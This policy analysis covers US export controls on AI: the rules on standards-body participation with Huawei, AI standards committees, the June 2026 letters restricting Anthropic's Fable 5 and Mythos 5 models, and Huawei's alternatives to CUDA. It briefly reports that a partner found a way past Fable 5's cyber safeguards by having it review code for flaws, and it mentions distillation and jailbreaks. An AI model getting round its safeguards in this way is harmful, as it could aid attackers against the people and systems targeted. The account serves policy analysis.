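|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May to August 2019 | What was necessary for work on 5G standards | Huawei and 68 affiliates | A recognised standards body; other parts of the EAR still applied |
| Rule of June 2020 | Low-level technology, but not software | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Release to members of a "standards organization", to help develop or revise a standard |
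| Rule of September 2022 | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | Organisations listed under the Entity List's main provision | A "standards-related activity", for a voluntary standard that someone intends to publish |
| Rule of July 2024 | The same | Anyone, as far as the EAR are concerned | A "standards-related activity", for a standard that is published or intended for publication |

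"Low-level" here covers EAR99 items, which are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the Commerce Control List. It also covers listed items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest kind of control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) justified the first rule by saying that American companies' proposals would get full consideration only if the companies could work in these bodies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* presented the rule as a return to the position before Huawei's listing, but only for standards work. Disclosing the same technology to Huawei for commercial purposes still needed a licence.

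The rule covered only Huawei's group of companies, but many standards bodies had other listed members. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision belonged to MPEG, the ISO/IEC group that writes video standards. An American engineer could therefore share a test result with Huawei but not with SenseTime. The association also asked BIS to extend the rule to software, test beds and work on standards already in use.

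BIS received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. Seventeen commenters warned that the restrictions reduced American participation. One raised an objection about patents. Standards bodies often ask members to promise reasonable licence fees for patents that any product following the standard must use. An excluded company makes no such promise, so it could charge everyone who uses the standard far more. Exclusion could therefore leave American manufacturers worse off even if it worked as intended.

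The 2022 rule met most of the association's requests. It covered software and defined the activity instead of the organisation. BIS described the rule as applying to the whole Entity List, but it lifted only the licence requirement in section 744.11, the list's main provision. By then BIS had also begun to list organisations under other provisions, and it later counted more than 400 such additions since June 2020. A company still had to check which provision applied to each participant.

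The Telecommunications Industry Association told BIS that the 2022 rule "effectively addresses the concerns" of its members (TIA 2023). But six of the nine commenters whose views BIS summarised in 2024 thought the controls still hindered American participation. One expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present.

### What the 2024 rule allows

Earlier rules left standards material subject to the EAR but waived some licence requirements. A simpler rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) puts qualifying technology and software outside the EAR, so BIS's separate restrictions on military and other end users no longer apply to them either.

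The rule defines a standards-related activity as "the development, adoption, or application of a standard". That includes revising, interpreting and implementing a standard, and testing whether products conform to it. A standard can be any document, intended for common and repeated use, that sets out rules or characteristics for products or the processes that make them. BIS dropped the requirement that compliance be voluntary because governments sometimes make voluntary standards compulsory later.

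Some of these changes respond to comments about work done after a standard is published. One commenter described "plugfests", where competitors connect unreleased products and confidentially work out why they fail to communicate. Others pointed out that most conformity testing happens only once products exist. Under the new text, a company can do this work for a published standard regardless of who else takes part, if the technology is low-level.

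Several limits remain:

- The exemption does not cover more tightly controlled technology, apart from the listed exceptions. Unpublished designs for AI chips in the H200's class still need a licence.
- It covers technology and software but not hardware. A company that gives Huawei a prototype to keep after a plugfest is exporting it.
- The standard must be public or meant to become public. A body may charge for it or give it only to members, as long as any interested person can pay and join. A consortium that admits members by invitation would probably fail this test.
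- General talk about the industry does not automatically qualify. Some commenters wanted BIS to exempt discussions of new trends and emerging issues too, but BIS declined to extend the exemption to everything that a recognised standards body does.
- Treasury sanctions are a separate matter, and a participant on the SDN List can still cause legal trouble.

BIS concluded that the national security threat from losing American participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level material, strengthening the "outweighs" it had used in 2022. One reason was that foreign governments coordinate and subsidise their companies' standards work, and another was that American manufacturers would have to redesign products to meet standards written without them. BIS also reported that standards bodies had come to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet.

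BIS did not estimate what Huawei would learn or how many American proposals the restrictions had prevented, so it had little basis for the word "far". Its judgement is easier to defend without that word. Companies can generally send such technology to unlisted Chinese companies without a licence, and what they contribute to a standard will mostly appear in the published text, so withholding it from one listed company does little to keep that company from getting it. If companies stay silent in the meeting, a competitor's design can become fixed in products for ten years or more.

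The exemption has outlasted a change of administration. As of April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had kept the wording, and its only addition, in October 2024, was some spacecraft software and technology.

The exemption for standards work may become more valuable in January 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end. That rule covers foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. In 2019 IEEE did not treat an engineer at an unlisted Huawei subsidiary as a Huawei employee if the engineer took part as an individual. The Affiliates Rule would remove that distinction and force companies to investigate who owns each participant's employer. For low-level standards work, the exemption makes this investigation unnecessary under the EAR.

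### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2020 that American standards bodies would be inclined to leave the country. The foundation behind RISC-V, the open processor standard, had already moved from the United States to Switzerland earlier that year. Its chief executive at the time, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members abroad had said they would be more comfortable if it were based outside the United States.

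The move gave only modest legal protection. The EAR apply to American technology wherever it is, and to much of what Americans do abroad, so an engineer at Intel has the same duties in Zurich as in California. The move mainly ensured that the US government could not regulate the organisation as an American company. It also reassured Chinese members, which include Alibaba and Huawei.

In 2023 several members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to act on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working on it with Chinese organisations. Supporters of restrictions worried that China was using the standard to escape its dependence on Western processor designs, which the United States can restrict. The department told lawmakers in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid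 harming American companies in the international groups working on RISC-V.

Such a licence would stop American engineers from discussing changes to the specification with Chinese engineers, who could keep making changes without them. Chinese companies could still use the specification, because it is already public. BIS would also have to narrow its exemption first, because since July 2024 work on a published processor standard has fit the definition of a standards-related activity. A control on unpublished chip designs based on RISC-V would be more practical, and BIS can already restrict those designs if they are advanced enough.

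### AI committees and agent protocols

AI standards come from several kinds of organisation, and Washington has a different degree of influence in each.

The world's main AI standards committee is ISO/IEC's SC 42. It was set up in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he was appointed.

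Huawei's influence is hard to find in ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the template ISO already used for its standards on managing quality and information security. A chair has no vote and is supposed to set national interests aside, but can influence which items come up first and when a group is considered to have reached consensus. Such influence leaves few traces in a published document, so the content of one standard is weak evidence for or against it.

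An ISO/IEC draft passes the final ballot if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote and none abstains, the draft needs at least 30 votes in favour, so a government that wants to stop it needs ten others to vote against it too. Neither China nor the United States can pass a standard alone, but a country that sends experts to the working group can change the wording long before the vote.

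The ITU is a UN agency, so governments are its full members, though companies also take part. Its recommendations are voluntary unless a country adopts them, as developing countries often do. Chinese companies have been active there, including with proposals on facial recognition. The US government has no realistic way to exclude them from a treaty organisation. If it told American companies to stay away, the Chinese companies it worries about would have more influence over the recommendations.

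Protocols for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, have started at individual companies rather than in formal standards bodies. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives models a common way to reach tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies work together. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation or a fund under it. Anthropic and its collaborators issued four versions of MCP in little more than a year, far less time than an ISO committee usually needs for one standard.

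The companies that write these protocols also build some of the most widely used models, and developers adopted the protocols before any formal committee had considered them. An American design became a common standard without anyone being excluded. Chinese companies use MCP too, and they can copy the specification and its code for the same reason they can copy PyTorch. The government could slow their proposals for changes by barring them from the meetings, but this would also give them a reason to promote a separate protocol while switching is still easy, because few companies have built much on the present ones.

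### How much influence China has gained

China has become more active in standards bodies. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese nationals headed ISO from 2015 to 2017 and IEC from 2020 to 2022. Huawei was among the largest contributors to the 5G standards. Chinese local governments have also paid companies for getting standards adopted. This rewards quantity, so the number of Chinese proposals is a poor measure of influence.

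Leadership and numbers in a standards body can matter less than expected. In 2016 companies in 3GPP, the group that writes mobile network standards, had to choose methods for correcting transmission errors in 5G. Huawei promoted polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred LDPC. The group adopted LDPC for user data and polar codes for control signals. Lenovo, a Chinese company with LDPC patents, had favoured LDPC in an early round. When Chinese internet users found out in 2018, they accused Lenovo of disloyalty. Chinese companies evidently did not always vote together, although the public anger gave them a reason to do so in future.

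In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners asked the ITU to work on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Critics feared that it would give governments more control over networks. Western governments and internet engineering groups opposed the proposal, and it failed to win acceptance even though a Chinese official ran the ITU. The opponents needed people there who understood the proposal well enough to argue against it.

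Both cases concern telecoms and ended years ago. Chinese companies may find more support in AI, where they now have more models and users of their own. Chinese telecoms companies can also influence a committee from outside by deploying a technology at home first, because it is difficult for the committee to reject a design that millions of people already use.

### Exclusion or better participation

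There is a serious argument for excluding Huawei from standards meetings, where it learns what its competitors plan to build. It also gets a chance to have its patents built into products, so that American companies must license those patents, and to gain a reputation that helps it sell equipment in third countries. If Beijing coordinates and pays for this effort, open meetings let a state-backed competitor benefit from rules that assume private companies act independently. Excluding Huawei could be worth losing some cooperation, especially if allies did the same.

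The US government cannot control who takes part in most of the standards bodies that matter. Export law governs American technology and the people who handle it, so the restriction falls on American participants. Huawei kept its seats after 2019, as BIS acknowledged, while American companies told their engineers to be careful. A restriction that all major allies adopted would be more effective, but it would probably produce a second set of standards for China and its customers. American manufacturers would then have to build for both or give up one market.

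Exclusion makes more sense for a small group of allies working on something sensitive, such as how to test whether a model can help design a weapon. The members may not intend to publish their methods, and the information is useful mainly because others lack it. Existing law suits this case because it does not exempt unpublished technology outside a public standard.

The alternative is to make it easier for Americans to take part. The US government's 2023 standards strategy named investment, participation and workforce among its objectives. If the government paid half the cost of 100 engineers who each cost their employers $300,000 a year, and the full cost of four $5,000 trips for each engineer, it would spend $170,000 per engineer, or $17 million a year. These illustrative figures suggest that placing experts on many committees would cost little compared with subsidies for chip factories.

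Opponents of funding can argue that Google and Nvidia have little need for help with travel costs. A subsidy might pay for work that companies would have done anyway, or fill meetings with people who have little to contribute, as some Chinese subsidies appear to have done. Sending another American engineer would not give the United States another vote in SC 42. The money would therefore help most if it went to universities, small companies and independent safety experts, who can improve a draft but have no product revenue to pay for their time. The government could judge the programme by how much of the text these participants write reaches the final standard.

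Faster visas for members of standards bodies would cost even less. One commenter told BIS that members had difficulty entering the United States for meetings. If visas came faster, more committees could meet there, and American engineers could attend without a long flight.

Participation looks like the better policy for public AI standards, mainly because of what happened from 2019 to 2024. The government tried a restriction, found that it discouraged its own companies from taking part, and loosened it under two successive administrations. The case for funding delegates is less certain, because nobody has measured what an additional delegate achieves.

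## Restricting access to hosted AI models

A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can exclude people more easily than a standards committee can, because every request goes through those servers. A government can use this power by forbidding the company to send the model's weights (its trained parameters) abroad or to answer requests from foreigners. The United States wrote a rule on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted access to two models by letter and withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

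### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever the developer decides. Users of a hosted model get only its answers, but these can be dangerous too. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a user in a restricted country could try to get missile guidance code from a model without having its weights.

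The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). 10,000 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need nearly five months to perform that many operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

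The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned versions, but it did not restrict ordinary queries. Its guidelines for approved data centres allowed customers to use models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. BIS would prohibit such access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

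The guidelines treated the interface as a way for weights to leak. If data could leave fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to limit the interface to narrow, well-defined functions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second.

The rule exempted weights that a developer deliberately published, so it could help keep a model's weights private but could not stop its developer from releasing them. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone.

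Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Entity List still restricts sending unpublished weights to Huawei.

### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

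Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it.

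Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but the letter also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Seattle, whose address looks like any other in the city. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that they can come through other companies' internal tools and from autonomous agents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have asked customers for identity documents, as banks do, but the order took effect immediately.

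On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model. It could vet a short list of organisations that run critical infrastructure, but not the general public.

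The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

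The 12 June letter cited a power to stop technology from reaching foreign military-intelligence services, but did not explain why these models posed that risk. The 26 June letter mentioned "diversion risks" and said Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments.

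*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, described the technique as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found were minor, already known, and detectable by other public models. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for weaknesses of this size, no leading company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block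 unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. These tests are specific enough for others to repeat, but Anthropic had much to gain from the result. They also cover only the examples in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have produced more harmful results in other cases.

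The government has published no evaluation to compare with them. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards used before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extremely strong. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The filter is the clearest security gain from the episode. Anthropic could have added it without taking the models offline, but the two sides disagree about whether the company would have done so without the letter.

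### Whether a reply is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied to every country, including Britain and Canada.

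BIS could justify a worldwide rule as a precaution, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in London. But both legal bases concern exports, so BIS also has to show that providing a user with an answer counts as an export.

BIS had long advised otherwise about both remote use of software and rented computing, and its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website when it sent the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Although someone can reverse-engineer object code with enough effort, BIS doesn't treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

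The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's knowledge through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But distillation takes far more queries than ordinary use, so the risk would better justify limits on heavy users than a ban on all foreign users.

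A more promising argument is that some of a model's answers could qualify as technology, which the EAR define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security reports a test of models from four American developers, in which each model produced information that probably fell under the State Department's weapons rules in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. Lutnick's letter named two models but did not specify any type of answer, so this argument supports a different order from the one he signed.

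Rozenshtein separates controls on weights, outputs and access, which would place very different demands on a provider.

| What the government controls | What the provider has to do | How strong the legal basis looks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secure the files and check which employees and partners receive them | Strong for unpublished weights, which are the technology itself |
| Certain answers | Recognise controlled information and know who is asking for it | Plausible, but no court has tested it |
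| All foreign access | Check every user's nationality, or shut the model down | Weak under BIS's earlier advice |

Controls on a model's answers match the danger most closely but are the hardest to carry out. Just Security notes that an expert can need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. The decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A provider can be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

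Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion because so many people used the models. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code. Treasury sanctions would not have been easier for the government to use. They already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the exemption for informational materials might be an obstacle, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

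In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS backed, but it had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, though they may instead have wanted to settle doubt about whether it had that power.

In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked about the evidence for the restriction and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler later told the House committee that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do. His statement does not settle whether the emerging-technology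 power required such a review.

A court might have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts, so the court never ruled on whether a reply is an export. A short restriction is hard to challenge in court because the government can lift it before a judge decides and still use the same legal theory next time.

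### What has replaced the letter

BIS has not replaced the letter with a published rule on access to models. In July, Kessler pointed instead to an executive order that the President had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners who get it early. Asked what would happen if a company did not come forward, Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", so a developer that declines to take part risks receiving a letter.

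Companies have mostly cooperated. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. Anthropic promised earlier access for government testers, faster reports of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and computing power for official research. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests licensing, although the June order disclaims it.

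The data-centre rule of November 2026 concerns chips, though WilmerHale thinks sellers may also have to check whether a data centre's customers provide AI models to Chinese companies. For models, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary classification, 0Y521, and publish the technical features it is concerned about. Developers would then know before release whether they needed a licence. The legal problem would remain, because listing a model does not make its replies exports.

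### Whether customers moved to other models

Critics of the letter say that it drove customers to Chinese models or to models they can run themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite several announcements that they say were not a coincidence. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

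The claim about advertising may be right, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. The announcements show that rivals expected fear of American controls to help them sell models, but they do not show how many customers the rivals won.

Critics cite the usage share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That share rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. At that average pace of more than three percentage points a month, it would have risen by about two points over 18 days even without Lutnick's letter. Only a faster rise could indicate an effect of the letter, and that effect would still be hard to separate from the appeal of GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators called probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

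Customers also had little immediate reason to choose a Chinese model. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the same evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months older. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to the newer Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Chinese models also carry legal risks for companies that must follow American export rules.

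Anthropic's records would allow a better test of whether the episode drove many customers away. Everyone lost access, but the letter was aimed at foreigners, so foreign customers had more reason to fear another letter. If they used Anthropic's models less after 1 July than before 12 June, and American customers did not, that would suggest a loss of trust. A rival's new model would distort the comparison only if it attracted one group more than the other. Nobody appears to have published such figures, so the claim remains unproven.

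### How a short shutdown can affect trust

The shutdown may have done harm even though no shift was measured, since companies may keep using a supplier they trust less while they prepare to leave it. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Rhodium Group found that the shutdown made companies want models of their own, but this finding concerns intentions, and acting on them costs money.

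A hypothetical company loses $50,000 for each day it cannot use its main model, so an 18-day shutdown would cost it $900,000. Keeping a tested backup ready would cost $60,000 a year and prevent 80 percent of that loss, or $720,000. The backup is worth paying for if the company puts the chance of such a shutdown above about 8 percent a year. If it expects a shutdown to last only three days, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. Before June 2026, few buyers had reason to put the chance anywhere near 8 percent. By raising their estimates, one letter can change their behaviour long after BIS withdraws it.

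The letter named only one company, so a model from another American provider would have been enough as a backup, and buyers did not need a Chinese one. Only a buyer who fears an order against all American providers needs an open-weight model or a foreign supplier. The limited release of GPT-5.6 makes that fear more reasonable, although in that case the government delayed a new model rather than withdrawing one that customers were already using.

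Buyers also have to guess what would lead to another letter, and the government's relations with Anthropic make this harder. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Some observers therefore saw the letter as punishment. If they were right, customers of companies on better terms with the White House have less to fear, but if the letter was purely about security, any sufficiently capable model could be restricted next. The government has not published criteria that would let a buyer tell which explanation is correct.

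Supporters of the letter can answer that a supplier would also lose trust if its model helped attackers break into banks, and that a government has to act quickly when it finds a serious flaw. But a government can act quickly without imposing a worldwide ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such cases. One such remedy would be to order a provider to block a particular technique within days and leave the rest of the model available.

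Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the letter arrived, so few companies can have built much on it. The same letter a year later would have disrupted far more work. Testing before release, as the June order envisages, should make late recalls less likely, because the government can raise its objections before customers depend on the model. Late recalls will still be possible, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

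## Selling chips to keep developers on American software

A company that loses access to an American AI model can usually switch to another within days, but replacing American chips takes much longer because the company also has to move its code. Nvidia and some US officials want to use this difficulty, arguing that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, Chinese engineers will keep depending on CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs only on those chips.

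### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that selling chips to China would keep developers on American software. He told analysts that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that American technology should support their work, to "help make the American tech stack the global standard" (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025). In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

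Nvidia had a financial interest in this argument, since Huang thought the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to the company. But Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that when Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, some officials also seemed to have concluded that the sales could slow China's push for chip independence. Nvidia's newer chips would stay banned, so the United States would keep its lead in performance.

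The argument depends on four claims:

1. Chinese companies will buy Nvidia's chips if Washington lets them.
2. Engineers who have those chips will keep writing for CUDA.
3. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, will stay weak because too few demanding customers use it.
4. Developers in the rest of the world will therefore keep building on American technology.

If companies buy the chips and leave CUDA anyway, China gains computing power and the United States gains only revenue.

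### How CUDA holds developers

Most developers use CUDA indirectly, through PyTorch. When their program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades tuning kernels and collecting them in libraries such as cuDNN, which covers deep learning. Its NCCL library moves data between chips when a job runs on more than one.

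As McMahon recounts in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when most people thought of its chips as hardware for video games. Nvidia gave the software away but kept the code closed, and made it work on gaming cards that many people already owned. It also helped scientists adapt their algorithms. In 2012, researchers used CUDA and Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current AI boom.

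An engineer who leaves CUDA gives up its tuned kernels, has to rewrite any custom ones, and loses the forums where someone has usually had the same error before. Newcomers rarely choose between platforms, because PyTorch works with CUDA by default and most training code assumes an Nvidia chip.

The strength of this hold depends on the work a developer does. A student who adapts a small model with standard PyTorch functions has little code to rewrite when switching. A laboratory that trains a leading model on thousands of chips writes its own kernels and tunes its communication code, so it has far more to rewrite, but it also has far more engineers to do it.

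### How Huawei works around CUDA

Huawei first released CANN in 2018, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei also offers its own framework, MindSpore, but developers can still use PyTorch on Ascend chips through torch_npu, an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN. Huawei has since renamed the adapter TorchNPU and added support for the Ascend 950DT, one of its newest chips, according to the company's *TorchNPU*. Huawei takes part openly in PyTorch's development, so the adapter can keep up with new versions.

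Huawei also supports ONNX, an open format that stores a trained model as a set of standard operations. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips, save it in this format and run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. CUDA can therefore lose the work of running models even if developers still use it for training.

Unlike Nvidia, Huawei has published the code for many components of CANN, its low-level software. Customers who find a fault in a published component can repair it without waiting for Huawei.

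Huawei's newest chips also make it easier for programmers to carry over habits learned on CUDA. On earlier Ascend chips, they had to arrange numbers in groups and apply each instruction to a whole group. With CUDA, they write instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs many threads at once. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 supports the CUDA style in hardware. Huawei devoted chip area to this feature even while shrinking the chip, which suggests that it takes the software problem seriously.

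McMahon cites complaints from early users. A Huawei researcher called Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use" with CANN, and an intern described work on the Ascend 910B as a road full of pitfalls. The intern often found no solution online and had to ask Huawei's engineers. One reader replied that CANN would not be mature until 2027. These are a few people's impressions from early 2025 or before, but they are consistent with Huawei's need to send engineers to large customers.

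On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's help. According to *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Tom's Hardware), the tools include a library for matrix multiplication, another for communication between chips, and support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. The matrix library has the same programming interface as DeepSeek's Nvidia version, so code that calls it needs few changes.

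Few people have taken up these tools so far. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* found that 515 GitHub users had starred the Ascend matrix library, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version. The comparison is unfair to the Ascend library, which had just been released and needs an Ascend 950 to run. Huawei says more than 5,200 developers use CANN each month, according to Dünya's *DeepSeek ve Huawei Nvidia’ya karşı birleşti*. Even a few thousand specialists can write kernels that everyone else uses.

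TileLang is a bigger problem for the argument than those numbers suggest, because DeepSeek used Nvidia hardware to develop a way of leaving it. According to 龙, in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek said that it first proved the language on Nvidia's platform and now uses it for most of the operations in training its V4 models. It also said that every TileLang operation it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. TileLang still relies on CUDA when it runs on an Nvidia chip, but the code DeepSeek's engineers write is no longer specific to Nvidia.

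### Moving a PyTorch model to Ascend

Huawei's *Automatic Migration* describes the easiest way to move code from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. A developer adds two lines at the top of a PyTorch training script, one to load the adapter and one to redirect calls meant for an Nvidia chip. If the script uses only common functions, it may then run without further changes, but most of Huawei's instructions deal with exceptions.

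| Part of the program | What has to change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch functions | The two added lines redirect them | Some functions have no Ascend version, and training stops |
| Communication between chips | The adapter replaces Nvidia's NCCL with Huawei's HCCL | A line that checks for the name "nccl" fails until someone edits it |
| Outside libraries | The developer installs versions adapted to Ascend | Some components have no automatic replacement, and a logging tool can crash the program |
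| Custom kernels | The programmer changes device calls, the division of work and memory use | The kernel exceeds a hardware limit, or runs slowly |
| Numerical results | The developer compares them with an earlier run | Training error jumps, or drifts away from the Nvidia run |

Huawei warns in a newer guide that differences between the chips' basic operations can make a converted script stop, and it leaves developers to find the cause. It recommends the conversion tool for development and debugging but advises against using it in production.

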